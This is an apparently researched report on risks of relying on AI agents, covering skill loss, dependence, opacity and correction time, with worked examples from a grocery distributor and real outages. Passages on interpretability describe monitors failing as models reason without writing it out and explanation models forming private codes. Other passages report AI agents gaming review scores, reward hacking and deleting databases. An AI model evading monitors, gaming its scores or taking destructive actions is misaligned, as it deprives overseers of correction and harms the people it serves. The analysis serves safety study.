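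Studies of airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, suggest that some skills last longer than others. Pilots largely kept the hand movements needed to fly, but in one simulator study 38% failed basic tasks that required keeping track of the situation. If planners are similar, they will still know how to place an order long after they can no longer tell which shops are about to run short.

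Supervising an AI system may not maintain the skills needed to do its work either. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which experienced programmers, asked to oversee coding agents, assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Similarly, a planner who spends the day approving orders does not practise working out what to order.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to generate hypothetical scenarios of what could go wrong if agents took part in 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations. The results therefore do not measure how common skill loss is. Of the 8,356 scenarios, 21.3% concerned the erosion of workers' abilities, most often the ability to question and check what the agent produced. About 97% of these erosion scenarios arose where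 the agent assisted a worker, and 3% where it replaced one.

The 21.3% is a share of invented stories, not of real workplaces or failures, and another model or prompt could have given a different figure. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own line of work and gave them an average of 4 out of 5 for plausibility, which shows that people in those jobs recognise the danger. The split between assisting and replacing is partly a matter of definition, since a worker the agent has replaced is no longer there to lose a skill. In the distributor's case, the 360 who left would count under replacement and the 40 who stayed under assistance, and the firm needs both groups in order to recover.

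### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of how skill loss might develop over years. They named it after a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, better AI can destabilise human skill. It has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *H* is people's capability without AI.
- *D* is the share of the work that they delegate to AI.
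- *K* is the capability of the AI.

Capability changes according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first half of the right-hand side describes learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants *α* and *β* set the rates of learning and forgetting.

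Delegation follows a second equation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*K* greater than *H*) and when others delegate a lot (*D̄* is average delegation). Delegation can lead to more delegation, because a planner who delegates loses some skill, which widens the AI's lead.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules and some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. The researchers put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85, and it moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other constants. Without the random variation, the equations have no such threshold below *K* = 1. In the simulation, chance pushes some people into heavy delegation earlier, and they do not return from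 it.

Interruptions help. With *K* at 0.90, a perfectly reliable AI left average capability at 0.13, while an AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time left it at 0.35. This is Bainbridge's irony in numbers, although the numbers come from assumptions. Deliberate practice has a similar effect:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Long-run human capability (*K* = 0.90) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
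| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in five, leaves people with 92% more capability than they would have with no requirement. That is still below 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the level at which people could cope. Only the 40% rule in the table reaches that level. The distributor could not meet even the 20% rule, because ordering for 200 shops by hand would take 80 planners and it has 40.

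The model assumes that everyone practises a little. A firm could instead have a few planners order by hand all the time, and they would stay skilled even if the others did not. The model also leaves out people who foresee the danger and decide to keep practising without a rule that requires it. Park and colleagues consider the objection that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another. In an extension with two skills, this helped only until the AI became good at both.

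The model has weaker evidence behind it than its equations might lead readers to think. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting for endoscopists from one number, the 21% fall over 12 weeks, and a formula with one adjustable constant will always fit one number. The model also fitted 20 years of school mathematics scores in 15 countries well with few constants, but many things besides technology changed in those schools. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

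To estimate where real AI stands, Park and colleagues divided models' scores on knowledge, coding, medical and legal tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so on this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. Test scores probably overstate what a model can do at work, as they acknowledge. But the practice figures in the table assume an AI at 0.90, and they would presumably be worse for a stronger one.

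The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The learning equation supports this only if people learn very slowly. If they stop delegating completely (*D* = 0) and start with no skill, they reach half of full capability in a time of about 4.6 ÷ *α*, where *α* is the speed of learning. Progress is very slow at first but speeds up as they learn. Making *ε* a hundred times smaller would only double the time, so the result depends mostly on *α*. The school scores gave a value of 0.013 for *α*, and if that is an annual rate, reaching the halfway point would take about 350 years. But a trainee planner who got halfway in six months would be learning about 700 times faster. The model is more convincing on why people keep delegating while the AI works than on how long they would take to relearn a job once they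 had to.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after a dispute over whether the company could restrict their military use. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider.

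At the time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted it there, said swapping one model for another was simple. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the rest of the process is slower because staff have to disconnect each piece of software that uses the model, and the replacement must pass security reviews. Users have also learned from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check, and the new model makes different mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in the article, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes.

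On 10 September, 195 days after the order, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's tools (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, removing one way the Pentagon might have returned to those tools (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using them, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The replacement took a little over seven months, about 40 days longer than planned.

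Accounts differ on when the most important work finished moving. Michael said that all the work on Maven, a system that analyses intelligence data, had moved months earlier. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, cites BBC sources who said that the military was still using Claude for intelligence analysis in early October, including in operations against Iran. A former official told the BBC that such tools were not plug-and-play and that removing them would be painful. If the BBC's sources are right, the most important work was among the last to move.

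The seven-month replacement time is for one supplier under favourable conditions. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it installed the alternatives, and OpenAI agreed within hours of the blacklisting to supply its own models. If Anthropic's service had stopped without warning, staff would have worked faster to replace it, but they would have had to do without it until they finished. According to Kahn, Claude also worked more like a chatbot than an agent and could not trigger physical actions. A firm whose agents place orders and dispatch lorries would have more to reconnect and test. A grocery distributor has no classified networks, however, so its approvals should be much quicker.

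The other two measures are harder to estimate. The Pentagon replaced one company's models with others, so nobody has published how much of the work it could have done without AI. As for the cost, Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong motive to praise the replacement, but it is plausible that a forced change to a newer product sometimes improves the service. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

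The case is good evidence that even a rich organisation with willing alternative suppliers can need months to change its AI. It is also evidence that an organisation can sometimes remove a model after building it into its work. It does not show whether people could have taken the work back.

### Whether the off switch becomes too costly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that people may eventually be unable to undo their reliance on AI. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to run things themselves, and essential infrastructure and markets come to rely on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. People can still turn the AI off, but the cost of doing so becomes "more and more prohibitive". The paper compares this to the power grid, which a country cannot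 turn off without immense costs.

They don't estimate those costs or say when they would become too high. Suppose the distributor's managers suspect that the agents have a serious fault, which would cost $100 million in lost sales if it were real and they did nothing. They can prevent the loss by switching the agents off for a week while engineers investigate. With a surviving share of 10%, that week costs up to $35 million in sales, so they should switch the agents off only if they think the fault is at least 35% likely. The threshold falls to 19% with a surviving share of 50%, and to 4% with a share of 90%. The more the firm depends on its agents, the more certain its managers need to be before they act. A dependent firm may therefore run a faulty system for longer, even though anyone in the control room could switch it off.

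But the power grid also shows that an organisation can depend on a technology without depending on any particular machine or company. No country could do without electricity, yet grid operators close old power stations and open new ones all the time. By the end of the year, the Pentagon no longer had Anthropic as a supplier but needed AI as much as before. Switching models may be enough if the fault is in one company's model, but only people or simpler software can take over if a fault affects every available model or an organisation has to stop using AI agents altogether.

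*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* replies that handing over decisions does not by itself make the loss of control permanent. People may keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to show that all of these disappear, and their argument about competition shows only why firms might neglect them. The distributor could keep its delegation reversible by maintaining a fallback and using it regularly. For example, its planners could run a different group of shops by hand each month. The distributor would then know its surviving share from experience, and would find out if the records had become unusable or the pace too fast while the agents still handled deliveries to most of its shops.

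This reply is convincing for a single firm that has paid for its fallback, but weaker for an economy in which most firms have not. A distributor that needs 360 planners in a hurry can try to hire them from its rivals. If 20 distributors each need that many in the same month, they will be looking for 7,200 people with a skill that hardly anyone has practised for years.

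## What it means that people cannot understand the system

Even if the grocery distributor had kept all its planners in practice, they might be unable to tell why its agents had ordered ten times too much milk. This could happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a better contract could help if the company that supplies the model knows the answer and keeps it secret, but not if nobody knows how the model reached its decision.

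### Four sources of opacity

Discussions of opacity in machine learning usually start with a 2016 account by Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the three forms she distinguished. Intentional concealment means that a developer keeps parts of a system, such as its training data, inside the organisation. Technical illiteracy means that users lack the knowledge to interpret the system. Cognitive mismatch means that the system reaches answers in a way that does not fit any explanation a person could follow.

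*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests remedies for these forms. Education and independent experts can make up for a lack of knowledge, and simpler models can reduce the mismatch, though they may be less accurate. Concealment is hard to eliminate because companies and governments benefit from it.

Technical illiteracy is the easiest of the three sources of opacity to fix, because a firm can hire people with technical knowledge. For a firm that runs on AI agents, the volume of what the agents produce and the interaction of many systems should be listed as separate sources. With illiteracy set aside, the four sources of opacity are internal workings, volume, interaction and secrecy.

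A language model calculates with billions of numbers that training set, not a programmer. If the distributor's agent dropped a reliable strawberry supplier, a developer with full access to the model could look up every number behind the decision and still not know whether the agent had reacted to a late delivery, a price or a phrase in an email.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who could in principle understand a machine may be unable to do so in practice because it has too many parts. Similarly, a machine can produce too much output for people to understand, even when each item is simple. Any one of the distributor's 200,000 daily orders might make sense to a planner, but its 40 planners cannot read them all carefully. The firm could reduce this kind of opacity by paying for more planners.

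Even simple systems can behave in ways that are hard to explain when they interact. Suppose the distributor's agent orders 10% more strawberries whenever the price rises by 5%, to stock up before it rises further. The supplier's agent raises the price by 5% whenever orders rise by 10%. Each rule looks sensible on its own. After seven rounds, the price is up 41% and orders have nearly doubled, although shoppers want no more strawberries than before. Neither firm can see the other's rule, so the distributor's staff may conclude there is a shortage.

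Commercial secrecy is the kind of opacity Burrell calls concealment. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes companies that withhold a model's architecture and training data as intellectual property. The distributor would face this problem if its provider updated the model overnight and the agents began to favour larger deliveries. The provider's engineers might find the cause in an hour, but the distributor's staff would not know what had changed. Secrecy also makes the model's internal workings harder to study, because the tools for this need the model's internal numbers, which a firm renting a closed model does not normally get.

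### What interpretability research can deliver

Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. For years, its most ambitious aim was to break a network into components that people could understand and explain how they produce its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December that it had moved away from this aim (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

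Anthropic made the change partly because an easier method, having people or monitoring software read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

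An alternative is to translate the internal activity itself into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that does this with two language models. The first describes an activation, a list of numbers that the studied model computes as it processes text. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt numbers close to the originals. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test, although its output did not mention one. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

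However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that accurate rebuilding shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the numbers, not that the description is true. The two models could settle on a private code in which, for example, "the shop is closed on Sunday" means that the agent has detected a price rise. The second model would rebuild the numbers correctly, but a planner who read the description would be misled. In artificial tests where the researchers knew the right answers, pairs of models consistently developed such codes.

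*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether monitors could use such descriptions to tell a true account from a false one. With two open models, the monitors could identify which conversation a description came from, but they barely separated the true account from fluent false ones. A monitor that read the conversation itself almost always succeeded. Private codes did not explain the difference. Another test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe, a simple detector trained on activations, found this information, but monitors recovered little of it from the descriptions because some of it was lost in translation.

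More training does not by itself make descriptions of a model's activations reliable. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training with the standard method made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. A different training method kept the descriptions useful and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training could worsen performance on some of their auditing tests.

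Anthropic already runs monitors that build on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence, and the tests support that judgement. An investigator can treat a description as a lead and check it against other evidence, but a distributor with two days of stock may have to act before anyone has checked it.

Detectors built for a single known problem are closer to what an operator needs. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its task instead of doing it. A similar probe might catch an ordering agent that manipulates its cost score, but it would not be built to detect an unintentional mistake in ordering milk.

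Two papers also make a serious case for optimism about the original aim. Researchers had long thought that each of a network's neurons, the small units that do much of its calculation, mixed unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. Counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% have one main job, while researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. He presents this as a working hypothesis. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons in another open model. Using these descriptions, the judge could tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

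An engineer who knew what every neuron in a model does might still be unable to say why the agent had dropped the strawberry supplier, because so many neurons contribute to each prediction. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, observes that it is also unclear whether the findings carry over to the leading companies' closed models.

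### Silent failure

A system fails silently when its output looks normal but is wrong. If the distributor's agents stopped ordering, shops would soon call to complain. But if the agents ordered slightly wrong amounts, the lorries would still arrive and the invoices would still match the orders, so the firm might notice only disappointing results that month.

Two stories have become popular examples. In one, a drinks maker's AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept calling for more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. In the other, an AI customer-service agent approved refunds that company policy did not allow. Both come from an early 2026 CNBC article by Barbara Booth about "silent failure at scale". DigitalToday's retelling attributes the refund story to Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president responsible for security software, but does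 not say who told the drinks story. Another retelling, Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, adds that the refund agent was pursuing positive reviews.

Neither retelling names the companies or reports how long the faults lasted, so the many repetitions of these stories add no independent evidence. The stories are still plausible, although a company that sells security software has a commercial reason to tell them.

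The drinks maker's trouble closely resembles Wiener's imaginary bottle factory. Anyone who counted the stock could have noticed the surplus, and its cause was easy to understand once somebody looked. A simple label scanner without AI could have caused the same problem. The case is therefore better evidence that firms can fail to watch their systems than that nobody can understand them. Nothing in the story suggests that the factory needed the system to run, or that other firms suffered.

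The refund case shows that a firm cannot always rely on customers to report an agent's errors. Customers have no reason to complain about a refund they were not owed, and if the firm scores the agent on reviews, the error will look like an improvement. A framework in Fortune (2026) sorts agents by how directly they affect customers, and describes failure in those that deal with customers directly as "immediate and visible". That is true of an agent that overcharges people, but not of one that gives refunds they were not owed.

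Spot checks help only if the checker can recognise a mistake. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the distributor's orders is wrong, or 200 a day, and a planner checks 500 orders at random each day. A planner who recognises every error in the sample will find the first after two days on average. If the errors look so ordinary that the planner recognises only one in ten, it will take about 20 days, and the agents will have placed about 4,000 wrong orders by then. The planner may then correct that first error without suspecting a pattern.

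### Code that no employee has read in full

Agents also write the software that a firm runs on. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI had written about 90% of the code of Claude Code, its programming agent. If the distributor's agents changed 10,000 lines of code a day and a careful reader could read 300 an hour, reading every change would take four people working full time. Firms in a hurry are likely to read the parts that seem important and rely on automated tests for the rest.

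Rohde's paper reviews other people's studies. The strongest is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects that they knew well. They were 19% slower with AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to clean up its code. Programming agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to the present. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because it suggests that a team can misjudge how well its AI-assisted work is going. The trial did not measure how many faults reviewers miss, but its programmers knew the code unusually well, and a firm that has cut its staff will have fewer such people.

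Participants in the trial also complained that the AI missed requirements for keeping new code compatible with old. Such code can do what the programmer asked and pass the tests for its own part of the software, but break a rule that another part relies on.

The distributor's milk order could have started with a change of units. Suppose an agent rewrites the warehouse program to count milk in single cartons instead of cases of ten. The new program converts every figure correctly and passes all its tests. But an old ordering program, which nobody mentioned to the agent, still reads the warehouse's figures as cases. When the warehouse reports that the shops need 500 cartons, the ordering program buys 500 cases. A reviewer who read every line of the change would find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have to remember that the old program existed and know how it counted.

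A firm can also have a second AI agent check AI-written code. The agent can read all the firm's programs together, which no employee has time to do, and might well notice the two ways of counting. Formal verification offers stronger assurance, because a computer-checked proof shows that a program meets a written specification in every case. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models make this feasible at a much larger scale. But a proof covers only what the specification includes. A proof that the warehouse program counts cartons correctly would succeed, and the shops would still get too much milk. If the specification required all programs to use the same unit, the proof would fail and reveal the fault without anyone reading the code. People would then not need to understand as much of the code, but they would have to know more about what the business requires of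 it.

### Relying on aircraft and colleagues

A sceptic may reply that people safely rely on many things they do not understand. Few passengers could explain how a jet engine works, and no manager can trace a colleague's decision through the colleague's brain cells.

Passengers do not understand the aircraft they fly in, but its designers can calculate how it will behave, and investigators can usually find out why one crashed. Opacity matters when the people responsible for a system cannot understand it. In the same way, shops can safely ignore how the distributor's agents work if the distributor's own staff know. The aircraft comparison supports trust in systems that experts understand, but experts do not understand large language models.

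Colleagues are a better example for the sceptic, because managers trust them even though nobody can fully explain how they think. Managers rely on colleagues' records, their answers to questions and their habit of asking for help with unfamiliar work. Some of these reasons for trust can also apply to AI. A firm can keep a record of an agent's work, question the agent and limit what it may buy. It can also test the agent in thousands of simulated emergencies, far more than a human planner would tolerate.

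But the comparison is weaker in two respects. First, an agent's written reasons may leave out much of what produced its decision, as Lindsey's worry about unwritten reasoning implies. People's explanations can be unreliable too, but managers have long experience of how people go wrong. Second, the agents share a model, so a strange pattern in it could affect all 1,000 shops. When the distributor had 400 planners, one planner's strange idea about milk affected two or three.

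A system can be safe even if people cannot understand it. A good record can justify trusting the system without an explanation of how it works, as long as future conditions resemble those in which it built that record.

### Two grid controllers

Suppose the operator of a power grid has to choose between two automatic controllers that balance supply and demand. Engineers can understand every rule in the first, but it has never run a real grid. Nobody can interpret the second, which has run this grid for ten years without a serious failure.

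On an ordinary day, the operator should prefer the proven controller. In ten years of use, it has handled most of the weather, demand and equipment faults that a normal week is likely to bring. The readable controller may contain mistakes that its readers missed, and rules that look right on paper can work badly with real equipment.

However, ten years without a serious failure are weaker evidence than they sound. If serious failures happened at random about once every 3.3 years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out only failure rates higher than that. Equally clean records from a hundred similar grids with the same controller would rule out rates higher than about one failure per grid every 330 years.

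The record is least useful for conditions that the controller has never operated in. For example, if a combination of extreme heat, still air and a broken undersea cable has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, there is an 82% chance that it did not occur in the ten years. The proven controller may have learned something general about grids that also works in this case, or only patterns that hold in familiar weather. Ten good years are equally consistent with both. HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems*, a commentary on AI in infrastructure, argues that relying on such models makes operations more efficient in normal conditions and more fragile in exceptional ones. Its examples are hypothetical, so they explain how this could happen but don't show how often it does.

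If a controller's rules are readable, engineers can work through an emergency months beforehand, discover that the rules would reconnect a district too soon, and change them. They can also see what the controller does when no rule fits. During the emergency, the controller may perform no better than an unreadable one, and it acts within seconds, so nobody has time to read the rules. Afterwards, the rules would help engineers find the cause and decide whether a restart was safe.

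Simulation partly makes up for not understanding the proven controller, because the operator can test it on thousands of artificial emergencies and see how it responds. This works to the extent that the simulated grid is accurate and the testers have thought of the right emergencies. For conditions that nobody has simulated, the readable controller is the better choice if engineers have studied its rules carefully, but neither controller warrants as much confidence there as the proven one does on ordinary days.

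The operator could use both controllers and let the readable one take over when conditions fall outside the ten-year record. A temperature outside the recorded range would be easy to detect, but an unfamiliar combination of readings would be harder because each reading would look normal on its own.

Firms that buy AI agents in 2026 have a worse choice than this operator, because the system they rely on may be both unreadable and new. No agent built on a large language model has been in service for ten years. A provider may also replace the underlying model every few months, and much of the old model's record does not carry over to the new one.

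## How long correction takes, and when it comes too late

Even a fault that nobody understands does limited harm if the firm can restore normal service before its stock runs out. Correction time, the time from the start of a fault to restored service, has five stages: noticing, diagnosing, deciding, repairing and recovering.

### Two days of stock against four days of correction

Suppose the grocery distributor's agents start ordering ten times too much milk at hour 0. The milk fills the lorries, so the shops get no other fresh food. Each shop sees only one odd delivery, so nobody realises that the problem is widespread until hour 20, when a planner has heard from several shops. Engineers find the cause at hour 44. Managers take two hours to approve a repair, and the engineers take four to make it. From hour 50 the agents order correctly, but the warehouse is full of milk, the lorries are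 in the wrong places and suppliers need notice, so deliveries don't return to normal until hour 96.

| Stage | Hours taken | Ends at hour |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 | 20 |
| Diagnosing | 24 | 44 |
| Deciding | 2 | 46 |
| Repairing | 4 | 50 |
| Recovering | 46 | 96 |

The shops' stock runs out at hour 48, so they are short of fresh food for two days, nearly all of it after the engineers have finished. If the firm counts the outage as over once the software works, it will record 50 hours and leave out most of the shortage.

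At hour 20, the managers have the timely warning that Wiener thought an off switch required. Switching the agents off then keeps more milk out of the warehouse, but it does not put any other food on the lorries. The shops have 28 hours of stock left. If the 40 remaining planners maintain a tenth of normal deliveries, the stock lasts about 31 hours, and the shelves empty at hour 51 instead of hour 48.

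To avoid any shortage, the planners would have to make 28 hours of stock last for the 76 hours until deliveries are normal. They would have to handle at least 63% of normal deliveries from the moment the agents stop, or 75% if they need 12 hours to start.

### Stopping, reversing and restoring

The distributor can stop the agents in a minute. Reversing their actions means cancelling the milk orders and persuading dairies to take back milk already delivered, which may be impossible because milk spoils. Restoring the service means getting the right food to the shops. The distributor can restore the service without reversing everything, for example by paying for the surplus milk and pouring it away. It can also stop the agents without reversing their actions or restoring the service.

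An agent can finish doing harm before anyone can stop it. In April 2026, the AI programming agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). In October, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work. An off switch would have been useless in the nine-second case. A copy of the data that the agent had no permission to delete would have helped, as would a one-hour delay on large deletions.

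These press reports each cover a single company and give little detail about how an outage develops stage by stage. The best engineering records of this process are for ordinary automation, where programmers wrote every rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, it traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

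The fault began with Power Peg, a function of the router that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, the function would keep trading even after filling an order if anyone switched it on again.

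In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check. The events of 1 August then unfolded as follows:

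- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the account collected trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell where these came from.
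- **The next 45 minutes.** Technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** The orders stopped. From 212 customer orders, the router had made more than 4 million trades. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back.

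Stopping the router did not undo the trades it had already made, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once, so the delay came from diagnosing it and deciding what to do. The firm had no rule on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed one. Unlike a distributor with no fallback, Knight had little to lose by disconnecting, since the router handled only about 1% of US share trading. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. The failed repair also shows the risk of acting before the diagnosis is complete. Staff removed the newest change, which is often a sensible first step, but that change was the only thing protecting seven of the servers.

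The case is strong evidence for slow correction and, for about 45 minutes, for opacity. The people responsible could read every line of the program but could not work out what it was doing in the time they had. The case is weak evidence for the other conditions, because Knight could have managed without the router for a morning and most of the loss fell on Knight itself. Other investors did trade at distorted prices, and 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading in them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on controlling access to markets.

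### Amazon's fourteen and a half hours

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces its October 2025 outage to two automated processes that interfered with each other in its group of data centres in Northern Virginia.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. They look up its network address in a directory called DNS. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for the directory, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carried them out. The copies worked independently so that the system would keep working if one failed.

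On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. When it started work, it checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. Before it reached DynamoDB's main address, a faster Enactor installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster Enactor was deleting outdated plans at the time, and it deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just installed. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it. Checking a plan's age and deleting old plans are both sensible precautions, but their timing caused the failure.

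| Time (Pacific) | Time since start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 h | The directory entry became empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers traced the outage to the directory |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | They finished restoring the directory |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min | Customers could start new servers again, with many requests still failing |
| 10:36 a.m. | 10 h 48 min | New servers connected to the network normally |
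| 2:20 p.m. | 14 h 32 min | The main disruption ended |

Diagnosis took about 6% of the total time. More than 80% of it came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

Recovery was slow partly because of the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It has to check in with each server every few minutes, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew contact with a huge number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and the system put them back in the queue. AWS also had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

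A backlog of network settings then built up. New servers started without the settings they needed, so an automatic health check kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. The outage had also damaged some of the tools that engineers needed for recovery, and customers could not open a support case until 2:40 a.m. Some customers of Redshift, a service for analysing data, waited until 4:05 a.m. the following day.

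The outage met the conditions of slow correction and spread, and many of AWS's customers could not do without AWS. But they depended on it for rented computing, not for AI, and the original fault was opaque for less than an hour. AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. It could evidently keep its directory running for a while without this automation, whereas the distributor cannot keep operating without its agents.

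### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency all had failures. People suspected a single cause, and many thought it was AI.

The Microsoft outage came first, on Thursday 12 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Servers stopped responding, and the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. A Microsoft executive called the result a "cascading failure", according to Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage*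 (2026), and the company had encountered the bug before.

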